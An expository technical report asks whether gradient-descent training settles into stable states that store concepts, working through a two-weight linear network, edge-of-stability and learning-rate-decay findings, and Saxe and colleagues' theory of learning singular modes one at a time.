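# Does gradient descent settle into stable modes that store concepts?

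## What would it mean for training to settle into a stored concept?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the first half of a sentence, and passes it through layers of multiplication, addition and nonlinear functions to produce an output, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. Training sets the weights. Nearly all training today uses some version of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

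Anything that moves under a fixed rule is a dynamical system, and many dynamical systems settle. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at the bottom of its swing and returns there if someone knocks it. In one account of training, the weights similarly move downhill in loss until they reach a stable state, and that state, or some part of it, is what the network has learned, including concepts such as "dog". This account combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Separating them requires a few terms and an example with two weights.

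### How training moves

For each training example, a loss function compares the network's output with the right answer and returns a number that is larger for worse answers. The network's loss is the average of these numbers. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so we can picture it as a landscape. Each point on the ground is one setting of all the weights, and the height at that point is the loss. The ground is called weight space. It is a plane for a network with two weights and has billions of dimensions for a large language model.

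The gradient at a point is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent steps the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. A real training set is too big to go through at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch, for each step. On average, an SGD step matches the step the whole training set would give, but each one is noisy.

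Theorists often go in the opposite direction and make training smoother than it is. Let the step size shrink towards zero and the jumps merge into a continuous path, gradient flow, which is much easier to do calculus on. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that if the loss is smooth enough and cannot fall below some floor, exactly one such path leaves each starting point, and it carries on for all time. (Carrying on for all time is weaker than coming to rest.)

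Gradient descent stops at any point where the gradient is zero, which is called a fixed point. A fixed point can be unstable. At a saddle, for example, the loss decreases in at least one direction, so after a small nudge that way, gradient descent moves the weights further away. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system returns to after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there.

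### Two weights

Take the smallest network that has two layers. It multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$, which gives a hidden value $ax$, and multiplies that by a second weight $b$, which gives the output $abx$. The task is to output $sx$ with $s = 1$, which is to say, to copy the input. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2 .$$

Any pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (10, 0.1). These solutions form a hyperbola, with a second branch where both weights are negative.

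The only other fixed point is the origin, where the gradient is zero because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) gives the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) for this same loss. At the origin, the Hessian has eigenvalues $+1$ and $-1$, so the loss curves up in one direction and down in the other, which makes the origin a saddle. Under gradient flow, a start exactly on the line $b = -a$ converges to the origin. Every other start ends on the positive or negative branch of solutions, depending on which side of the line it is on.

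Where on the branch does it end? Gradient flow moves the weights by

$$\dot a = (s - ab)\,b, \qquad \dot b = (s - ab)\,a ,$$

and so the quantity $a^2 - b^2$, the imbalance between the layers, changes at the rate $2a\dot a - 2b\dot b = 2(s-ab)(ab - ab) = 0$. It never changes at all. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, use this to solve for the weights. If $d$ is the imbalance at the start, then at the end, where $ab = 1$,

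$$a^2 = \frac{d + \sqrt{d^2 + 4}}{2}, \qquad b^2 = \frac{-d + \sqrt{d^2 + 4}}{2}.$$

The first two rows of the table below are ordinary training runs. The last two show gradient flow resuming after the finished network's weights are pushed slightly away from (1, 1).

| Start | $a^2 - b^2$ | End | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.46 |
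| (1.25, 0.8), a push along the curve | 0.92 | (1.25, 0.8) | 2.20 |
| (1.2, 1), a push off the curve | 0.44 | (1.12, 0.90) | 2.05 |

Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at a point, which is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. On the solution curve, it equals $a^2 + b^2$. The other eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector points along the curve.

The two trained networks compute the same function, though one has weights (1, 1) and the other (2.06, 0.49). They also trained at very different speeds. Under Min and colleagues' rate formula, the loss falls at a relative rate of $2(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 0.04 at the first start and about 8 at the second. The first network starts close to the saddle and hardly moves for a while, so it takes about 2.3 units of time to bring the product $ab$ up to one half, compared with about 0.12 for the second.

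After the push along the curve, the loss is still zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay where the push left them. After the push off the curve, training brings the loss back to zero, but at (1.12, 0.90) instead of (1, 1). Only a push that keeps the imbalance at zero, such as one to (1.1, 1.1), leads back to (1, 1). So the whole set of solutions is an attractor, but (1, 1) alone is not, even though it is a fixed point and a global minimum of the loss.

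### How much of this survives in real training

Three things about the example are too clean: the infinitely small steps, the absence of noise, and the two weights.

With finite steps, the imbalance does change. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studies this same loss and shows that each step multiplies the imbalance by exactly $1 - \eta^2 r^2$, where $r = ab - 1$ is the remaining error. For modest steps the change is small. At a step size of 0.1, training from (2, 0.1) ends at about (2.05, 0.49), and the imbalance falls from 3.99 to 3.95. When steps are large for the curvature, the change is no longer small. In simulations of this example, *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* finds changes as large as the imbalance itself. In both cases, if the error goes to zero, the factor goes to 1 and the imbalance stops changing. Training still doesn't undo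 a push along the curve, provided the loss is not too sharp at the new point for the step size.

Noise changes the answer if it persists. In the copying task, the training examples all agree, so every minibatch has zero error on the solution curve and SGD stops there, as gradient descent does. But if the target at each step is 1 plus a fresh random error, the error never dies out and the factor stays below 1 on average. Hofmann shows that the imbalance then slowly shrinks until the weights fluctuate around the balanced solution. Near (1, 1), with a step size of 0.1 and errors of standard deviation 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by about one part in 9,000 per step by his formula, while a displacement off the curve shrinks by a fifth. The attractor therefore looks like the curve over a hundred steps and like the point over a hundred thousand. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight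 towards zero, would also shrink the imbalance.

The flat direction in the example comes from a symmetry: multiplying $a$ and dividing $b$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Larger networks have more such symmetries. Nguyen and Montúfar work through the case in which $a$ and $b$ are two-by-two matrices. The eight weights can then move in four independent directions without changing the function, but gradient flow conserves only three independent quantities, not the four that an analogy with physics would suggest. Nonlinear networks can have these symmetries and conserved quantities too. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that in feedforward networks with homogeneous activations, such as the common ReLU, gradient flow conserves a counterpart of $a^2 - b^2$ for each hidden neuron: the squared size of its incoming weights minus that of its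 outgoing weights.

This fits poorly with how the literature often uses the word "attractor". *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) calls the minima of the loss "attractors of this flow", with basins of attraction that divide up weight space, though it also allows for "flat valleys" in brackets. It is a conceptual essay that ranges from the Big Bang to machine learning, and it tests nothing about trained networks. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) reports a single major attractor around the global minima for both losses. In that paper, "attractor" means a cluster of points with nearly zero gradient found by sampling walks, which is a looser sense than a place the weights return to after a push.

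Badger (2022), in *Why Deep Learning Generalizes*, uses this picture to argue that training finds the more stable minimum. He compares two minima whose basins of attraction have widths in the ratio 2 to 3 along each dimension. In a thousand dimensions, the smaller basin has a volume about $10^{176}$ times smaller, so a random start practically never lands in it. The arithmetic is right, but the argument requires each minimum to have a basin with some volume, and in the two-weight example no single solution has one. The starts that end at (1, 1) under gradient flow are those with $a = b > 0$, a half-line, which has no area. The same is true of every other solution on the curve. A similar argument might still work for comparing whole valleys, but that would have to be shown separately. These works show how natural the picture is, but none of them is evidence that training settles at attracting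 points.

### Where training moves and where the network runs

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. For each input, the network computes a set of internal values, its activations, which belong to a different space from the weights. In the example, weight space is the plane of pairs $(a, b)$, and activation space is the line of possible values of the hidden quantity $ax$. For the input $x = 1$, the hidden value is 1 in the first trained network and 2.06 in the second. Both values represent the size of the input, but on different scales, and the second layer cancels the difference.

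The word "attractor" is used for both spaces, which causes a good deal of confusion. In weight space, training moves the weights. In activation space, the weights stay fixed while the network's internal state changes, and that state can settle only if the network has some kind of loop that updates it repeatedly. Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, have such a loop. An autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) gets one if its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019) argues that the attractors of this loop come from training and not merely from the architecture's ability to fit the data. Training that settles in weight space can therefore create attractors in activation space, but it can also create none, as with the copying network, so finding an attractor in one space is not evidence of one in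 the other.

### Four things called a mode

The term "mode" is even more ambiguous, because it can refer to at least four distinct objects. The claim that "the network stores concepts in its modes" means something different for each.

The oldest use of "mode" comes from statistics, where it means a peak of a probability distribution. For the usual losses, a low loss corresponds to a high probability, so people call a minimum of the loss, or the low region around it, a mode. In the example, the positive branch and the negative branch could each be called a mode. Researchers often use a more precise test, in which two trained solutions lie in the same basin if the loss does not rise along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the most that the loss on this line rises above the value interpolated from its ends. Between (1, 1) and (2.06, 0.49) the barrier is only 0.009. Between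 (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) it is about 2, four times the loss of a network that outputs zero, even though a curve of perfect solutions joins the two points. A basin in this sense differs from a basin of attraction, which this report always calls by its full name.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into singular modes. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength, which is how much the matrix stretches the first onto the second. A linear network trained to reproduce a matrix from suitable starting conditions learns each mode as a separate copy of the $ab$ example, with the mode's strength as $s$. The copying task has one singular mode, of strength 1.

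Data modes are the components of some decomposition of the data distribution, ranked by how much of its structure they account for, so they can be defined without a network. In a collection of face photographs, the first mode might be overall brightness and a later one the direction of the light.

A trajectory mode is a direction in weight space along which many weights moved together during a recorded training run. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) defines these modes as the directions found by saving the weights at intervals, stacking the differences between consecutive saves into a matrix, and computing its singular value decomposition. The amount of movement along each mode varies over the run. The modes can be computed only after the run, from the complete record, and Honarvar notes that they depend on the choice of coordinates and on when the weights were saved. In the first run of the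 example, the weights travel straight up the diagonal, so there is one trajectory mode, with equal parts of $a$ and $b$. In the second run, the leading mode lies almost entirely along $b$. The two runs have the same task, singular mode and final function, but their trajectory modes point in quite different directions.

### Features, concepts and three claims

A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and represents internally. An image classifier may represent curved edges, fur, or a statistical texture that has no name in any language. In this report, a concept is a feature that a person can name and that affects the network's output. If a hidden value tracks fur but the output would be the same without it, fur is a feature of that network but not a concept. The nameless texture is not a concept either, however much the output depends on it.

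The original question now comes apart into three claims.

1. Training settles: the weights, or at least some set that contains them, reach a state to which training would return them after a small disturbance.
2. What training settles into corresponds to features, so that from the settled object one could say which features the network has.
3. That object is how the network stores the concept.

The first can hold without the second. Badger trained image networks on random noise, and they fitted it easily. Low loss on noise shows that training found something, but the data contains nothing for a person to name. In the two-weight example, gradient flow preserves the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ exactly throughout training. The random start sets this imbalance, which carries no information about the target $s$, so a stable property of trained weights may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

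The second can hold without the third. If every settled state had its own list of features, the correlation between these two descriptions of the network would be useful for prediction, but we still wouldn't know which part of the weights lets the network recognise a dog. In the example, the candidates are the pair (1, 1), the whole curve, and the product $ab$, and only the product determines the output.

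A network can store a concept without an attractor, because nothing changes its weights once training ends. Saying that the concept sits in an attractor of weight space adds the claim that training would bring the concept back if the weights shifted. In the example, the pull towards the curve is proportional to $s - ab$, and $s$ comes from the training data, so removing the data removes the pull, even though the network still copies its input exactly as before. An attractor in weight space depends on the architecture, the loss, the data and the update rule together, and a network in use has only the architecture. An attractor in activation space needs only the frozen weights and a loop to run them in, so it is closer to what most people mean by a memory.

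## Do the weights stop moving when the loss stops falling?

The weights can keep moving after the loss stops falling. They come to rest in the copying network because its training examples are all consistent with each other, but the examples in a large dataset rarely are. The same half-sentence can continue in many ways, so no setting of the weights predicts every continuation, and each minibatch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction.

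### A flat loss on sloping ground

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They used the standard schedule of 90 passes through the data (epochs), with a step size that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold every 30 epochs. They tracked the loss and the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient for the whole training set and would be zero at a fixed point. Within each 30-epoch stretch, the loss levelled off but the gradient norm stayed roughly constant.

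To check whether the steps were too large, they repeated the run with constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient norm didn't go to zero in any of these runs, and smaller steps gave larger gradients. The loss was still falling at epoch 90 at the two smaller step sizes, so the runs may have been too short. They extended the 0.01 run to 300 epochs, but it made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and its gradient norm didn't fall either. They found the same pattern in a language model, a four-layer Transformer-XL trained on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103, both at constant step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.00025 and under a schedule that gradually lowers the step size.

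Measurement error is a more serious worry, because estimating a gradient from a sample of the data overstates its length. On ImageNet, the estimated length fell from 2.68 with about 600 images to 0.70 with about 160,000. But the last few doublings of the sample size barely changed it, so most of that 0.70 is probably real.

On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset whose training images the network can fit almost perfectly, the gradient norm did go to zero. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. When this loss is close to zero on every example, the gradient must be small too, as long as the weights stay bounded. So the finding applies to networks that can't fit all their data, which include language models. Defazio (2025) points out in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End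 of Training* that when a model trains on each text only once, minibatch gradients stay large even near a minimum, because the text itself is unpredictable.

A gradient norm above zero shows that the weights aren't at a fixed point of the loss, but it doesn't show whether they are jittering around one spot, travelling slowly, or moving in a loop. Chaudhari and Soatto argued in 2018 that the most likely paths of SGD resemble closed loops because minibatch noise is far stronger in some directions of weight space than in others.

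### Can the distribution settle instead?

Zhang and colleagues propose thinking of trained weights like the air in a sealed room, where the molecules keep moving but the density stays the same. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over weight settings that one more step of training leaves unchanged. If the weights follow such a distribution, each step can move them without changing the expected loss. A fixed point is the special case with all the probability on one setting.

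Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in loss per step goes to zero over a long run, at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ steps. This average must shrink for any bounded loss, even one that swings between 1 and 5 forever, because the changes over a run add up to the difference between the first loss and the last. They acknowledge this limitation and cite a counterexample by the mathematician Jean-Christophe Yoccoz, in which a continuous rule on a bounded space produces running averages that never settle. Using nothing specific to gradient descent, they prove that if each update keeps the weights inside some closed, bounded region, the averages at a suitable selection of times approach an invariant distribution.

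The theorem's conditions are also severe. For an ordinary network, it requires starting weights so small that weight decay keeps them small for good. With a weight decay of 0.0001 and ten layers, every layer always shrinks its input to about 0.3 times its original size or less. The final output is then less than a hundred-thousandth the size of the input, so the network has learned practically nothing. A second version of the theorem allows large weights but assumes batch normalisation (rescaling a layer's values to a standard mean and spread) in the last layer, where classifiers normally don't have it. The ImageNet runs fit the idea of a settled distribution well, but the theorem adds very little support for it.

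### The largest curvature that a step size can hold

Noise isn't needed to keep weights moving. Near a minimum, the loss along any one direction looks like a parabola $\tfrac12 S x^2$, where $x$ is the displacement from the minimum and $S$ the curvature. Its slope is $Sx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t .$$

The displacement shrinks only if the factor $1 - \eta S$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. For positive curvature that means

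$$S < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Above this limit, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, determines whether the minimum is stable at a given step size. A minimum can therefore attract the weights at one step size and repel them at a larger one.

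In the copying example, a step size of 0.5 puts the sharpness limit at 4. The solution (1, 1) has sharpness 2, which makes the factor zero, so a small push off the curve disappears almost completely in one step. The solution (2.06, 0.49) has sharpness 4.46 and a factor of about $-1.23$, so each step reverses the error and enlarges it by 23%. If training starts there with the product $ab$ one per cent too large, the error grows for about twenty steps, until it reaches about 0.4. But by Hofmann's formula, every swing also reduces the imbalance between the layers, which moves the weights along the curve towards flatter solutions. The swings then die down, and the weights come to rest near (1.80, 0.56), where the sharpness is about 3.5 and the network computes the same function as it did at (2.06, 0.49).

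Zhang and colleagues give an example in which gradient descent has no flatter minimum to move to. The function $100 \sin x \sin y$ has curvature 100 in every direction at each of its minima, so the limit on the step size is 0.02. At 0.01, gradient descent quickly reaches a minimum and the gradient vanishes. At 0.04, each step near a minimum multiplies the displacement from it by about $-3$, and the weights jump among a few points indefinitely. The running averages of the loss and the gradient norm still converge, but the average gradient norm converges to a value above zero.

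### Training at the limit

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness of real networks kept rising until it reached the limit of $2/\eta$, then stayed there. They trained with the full dataset at every step, so there was no minibatch noise. In a larger image network that they followed with nearly continuous steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

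Cohen and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The sharpness then stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200, while the loss kept falling, with many short rises along the way, even though the parabola calculation predicts that training should diverge. This regime is called the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the step size so that the limit rose from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately began to climb towards 300. The sharpness had therefore levelled off at 200 because of the step size, and not because the weights had settled at a minimum of the loss.

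What stops the blow-up? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an earlier argument by Damian and colleagues that keeps one more term than the parabola does. Let $\bar w$ be the centre of the oscillation, $u$ the sharpest direction and $x$ the current displacement along it. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar w + x u) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x S u + \tfrac12 x^2 \nabla S .$$

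The middle term changes sign with every swing and averages out. The last term contains $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and a step against it always lowers the sharpness. Wider swings lower it more. Averaging over the swings leaves a smooth path, the central flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac12 \sigma^2 \nabla S(w)\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared width of the swings, set to exactly the value that prevents the sharpness from rising past the limit. (With several directions at the limit, the formula needs a matrix in place of $\sigma^2$.) For a small vision transformer, the computed path stayed close to the actual weights over the long run, whereas gradient flow drifted away from them. The loss along the central flow never rises.

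Weights with a persistently large gradient may therefore make little net movement. Most of the gradient at the actual weights points across the valley and cancels over the following steps, so the gradient along the central flow is much smaller. The derivation of the central flow is informal and covers only training without minibatch noise, so it can't establish what happened in the ImageNet runs.

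The step size also influences where a run ends up when it converges. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that sharpness often finishes well below $2/\eta$ in small factorisation problems, but just under it in real networks. They constructed a simple function that behaves like the real networks. The copying network behaves like the small problems, finishing with a sharpness of 3.5 when the limit is 4. There is still no agreed explanation for why sharpness rises to the limit during training.

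### Language models

Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a language model, and training uses minibatches and optimisers that rescale the step for each weight. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore test for the edge indirectly. They take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), approximate the loss around it to second order, and simulate training on this approximation at various step sizes. If the simulation stays bounded at the real run's step size but diverges at a slightly larger one, the real run is at the edge. They applied the test to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters.

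Most runs spent long periods at the edge of stability. Runs with batches of 256 sequences spent less time there than runs with 512 or 1,024, and below a threshold batch size the effect disappeared after the early phase.

Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout pretraining. Weights with any negative curvature aren't at a minimum, however flat the loss curve looks. After the opening phase, the negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, but they still had to correct for it to run the test, because it would make the approximation diverge at every step size.

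Changing the optimiser doesn't remove the limit. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, on models from 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A version of sharpness suited to Muon still rose to a ceiling. With larger batches, each update came closer to completely reversing the one before, as it would if the weights were bouncing across a valley.

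### Turning the step size down

However, practitioners lower the step size toward the end of training, which makes the weights move less and the loss drop further.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop by picturing the loss as a river valley with steep sides and a river that slopes gently down. Minibatch noise keeps the weights up on the sides, which adds loss proportional to the step size. The weights also move downstream at a speed proportional to the step size. A run with large steps therefore makes fast progress that doesn't show in its loss curve until the step size is lowered and the weights sink to the river.

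They checked this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. At a constant step size, they saved the weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens (word pieces) and measured the loss along the straight line between the two. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the two points lie on opposite sides of a valley. They then went back to the 20-billion-token weights and lowered the step size over the next 5 billion tokens. Along the line from those weights to the new ones, the loss fell smoothly. Other landscapes could produce the same two curves, because each line covers only one direction in a space of 124 million dimensions. The theorems assume the valley, and the one for noisy training also assumes a straight river.

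Weights stop moving when the step size gets close enough to zero, even if they are halfway down a slope, so stopping doesn't show that they have settled. If the river valley picture is right, they still have further to go, because the formal definition of a river valley requires a gradient that never vanishes, and the river therefore always runs downhill. When Wen and colleagues took weights from the end of a decay phase and raised the step size again, training continued to make progress, in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. In this picture, decay gives the weights something like an attractor across the valley, where a small push would die away, but there is no point along the river for them to return to.

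Besides making the weights less noisy, decaying the step size can also move them to a sharper region of the loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness from how much a model's predictions change when random noise perturbs its weights. In checkpoints of five language models, this estimate rose as the step size fell, just as sharpness did when Cohen and colleagues cut the step size in their small networks. Cai and colleagues saw training return to the edge of stability after some cuts, but after large enough cuts it stayed in the stable regime for the rest of the run.

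### Length and direction

Weights can also keep moving in classifiers that can fit all their data. With cross-entropy there may be no minimum, because a more confident correct answer always has a lower loss. Take two weights $a$ and $b$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{-2a}) + \log(1+e^{-b})$, which represents two examples that the network gets right when $a$ and $b$ are positive. Gradient flow from zero increases both weights forever, at a logarithmic pace. Their ratio $b/a$, which fixes the direction of the weight vector, converges slowly to 2. It is about 1.66 after 1,000 units of time and 1.82 after a million. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that, for linear classifiers whose data a flat boundary can separate, the length of the weight vector grows without limit while its direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin.

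So here the direction settles and the length doesn't. Weight decay would stop the growth, and it also creates a situation that is almost the reverse. Most modern networks rescale the output of their layers, so multiplying a layer's weights $x$ by a constant changes nothing in the function. The gradient $g$ is then perpendicular to $x$, and by Pythagoras a gradient step makes the weights longer, by $\eta^2\|g\|^2$ in squared length. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ takes off about $2\eta\lambda\|x\|^2$. The length stops changing when the two are equal:

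$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|x\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}} .$$

Defazio trained an image network, ResNet-50, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, and the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm in each normalised layer soon reached the predicted value of about 0.045. At that ratio, each step still turns the weight vector by about a quarter of a degree, even though its length has settled. Weight decay also multiplies the existing weights by 0.99999 at each step, so after 100,000 steps only 37% of their original value remains, unless gradient updates have replenished it.

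Because $\eta$ is in the denominator, the balance changes when the step size falls. In a 120-million-parameter language model, Defazio saw the gradient norm more than double towards the end of training while the loss was still falling. Most of this rise disappeared when he adjusted the weight decay to compensate. The gradient norm can therefore grow for reasons that have little to do with the distance from a minimum, so this is another reason to be cautious about interpreting its exact size in the ImageNet runs.

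Different parts of one model can also behave differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed record of a language-model training run, shows that the query and key matrices, which determine what the model attends to, stopped growing in length somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens. After that, the rate at which they changed followed the step-size schedule. The value matrices, which carry the content that attention passes on, kept growing throughout the run, though more and more slowly.

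### What does settle

Continued movement in the weights would hardly matter if the network still computed the same function. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) describes a case close to this, in which weight decay can keep shrinking normalised weights with almost no effect on the function. But in the central-flow experiments at the edge of stability, a network's prediction for a single example fluctuates erratically from step to step, and only its average over time changes smoothly.

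| Object | Where it settles | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, averaged over many steps | ImageNet at a constant step size | Language models that are still moving down the river |
| Function | The copying network | Predictions at the edge of stability |
| Direction of the weights | Linear classifiers on separable data | Normalised layers with weight decay and a constant step size |
| Length of the weights | The same normalised layers | The same linear classifiers without weight decay |
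| Distribution of the weights | Plausible at a constant step size, though unproven for realistic networks | While the step size is changing |
| The weights themselves | Data that the network can fit exactly, with a loss that has a minimum and sharpness below the limit | ImageNet and WikiText-103 at a constant step size |

For large models, the first claim holds at best for averages and distributions. But a network in use is a single setting of the weights, in effect one draw from the distribution. If it stores the concept "dog", nearly every other setting where training could have stopped must store it too. A concept could survive this motion if the weights moved mostly in directions that don't affect it.

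## Are concepts learned one at a time, and do they stay once learned?

A two-layer network with no nonlinear functions learns its concepts one at a time and keeps them all. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training has an exact solution. Other networks learn in similar steps under some conditions and smoothly under others. Language models keep most of the features that form during training but drop some, and they continue to form new ones after their test scores level off.

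### One mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found the solution by describing the weights in coordinates taken from the task. The network multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get its hidden values, and multiplies those by $W_2$ to get its output. For a training example with target $y$, the product $yx^\top$ is a table of which outputs go with which inputs. Adding up these tables gives the input-output correlations $\Sigma$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and equally strong, $\Sigma$ contains everything about the data that affects training. Its singular value decomposition is

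$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

Each term is one singular mode, with input pattern $v_\alpha$, output pattern $u_\alpha$ and strength $s_\alpha$.

The modes normally interfere with each other during training, because they share the hidden neurons. But suppose each one starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. Then the interference is zero and stays zero. Each mode now has just two numbers, a weight $a$ into the hidden layer and a weight $b$ out of it, and they follow the equations of the copying network with the mode's strength as $s$. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal. Their product $p = ab$ is the amount of the mode that the network has learned so far, and it obeys

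$$\dot p = a\dot b + b\dot a = (s-p)(a^2+b^2) = 2p\,(s-p).$$

Integrating from a starting value $p_0$ gives the time it takes to reach any later value:

$$t = \int_{p_0}^{p} \frac{dp'}{2p'(s-p')} = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{p\,(s-p_0)}{p_0\,(s-p)} .$$

Solving for $p$ gives an S-shaped curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/p_0}.$$

The curve rises slowly at first because growth is proportional to $p$, and it levels off as $p$ approaches $s$. For example, two modes of strengths 3 and 1 might both start at 0.001, with the time constant set to 1.

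| Strength of the mode | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach half | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

When the stronger mode reaches half its final value, the weaker one has reached 1.4% of its own. The loss falls from 5 to about 0.5, pauses there, and then falls to zero. Smaller starting weights lengthen the pause without slowing either mode's climb. If both modes start at one millionth, the gap between the end of the first climb and the start of the second grows from 0.65 to about 3.

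Random starting weights don't meet the right-angle condition exactly, but Saxe and colleagues still found learning curves close to those the formula predicts when they ran simulations from small random weights. A network with tanh functions, a smooth kind of nonlinearity, gave similar curves on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

### Animals before birds

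In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) interpret the modes of a small dataset as concepts. The network learns to predict the properties of four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) from their names. In a version of their example with seven properties, all four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The decomposition of this dataset has four modes.

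| Mode | Strength | Items it separates | Main properties | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 2.65 | None, all four count alike | Grows | 1.49 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | Canary and salmon from oak and rose | Moves, has roots | 2.15 |
| Bird or fish | 1 | Canary from salmon | Flies, swims | 3.45 |
| Tree or flower | 1 | Oak from rose | Bark, petals | 3.45 |

The network therefore learns the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish. This order doesn't depend on the particular properties chosen. Saxe and colleagues also generated data from a simulated evolutionary tree, in which each property passes down the branches with a small chance of flipping, and showed that broader branches have stronger modes.

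Learning in this order produces temporary errors. The output for "a salmon can fly" is the sum of one contribution from each mode. The living-thing mode contributes 0.25 once it is complete, because one of the four items flies. The animal mode adds another 0.25, because one of the two animals flies. Only the bird-or-fish mode, which contributes −0.5, brings the total to zero. With the starting values above, the output climbs to about 0.38 near $t = 2.6$ before it falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who are sure that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from experience with worms.

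A single-layer network learns the same modes, but all at the same pace. Each reaches half its strength at $t = 0.69$, and no such errors appear. The network ends up computing the same function as the two-layer network. The steps come from having two layers, so they are evidence of how training proceeds, but we can learn very little from them about how the finished network stores what it has learned.

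Not every category in the data becomes a mode. Suppose that $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items form a category, and that $K_f$ of the $N_f$ properties are more common in it. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are here the probabilities of such a property inside and outside the category. If $C$ is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26 and passes. One of 30 items and 30 properties has 0.71 and doesn't.

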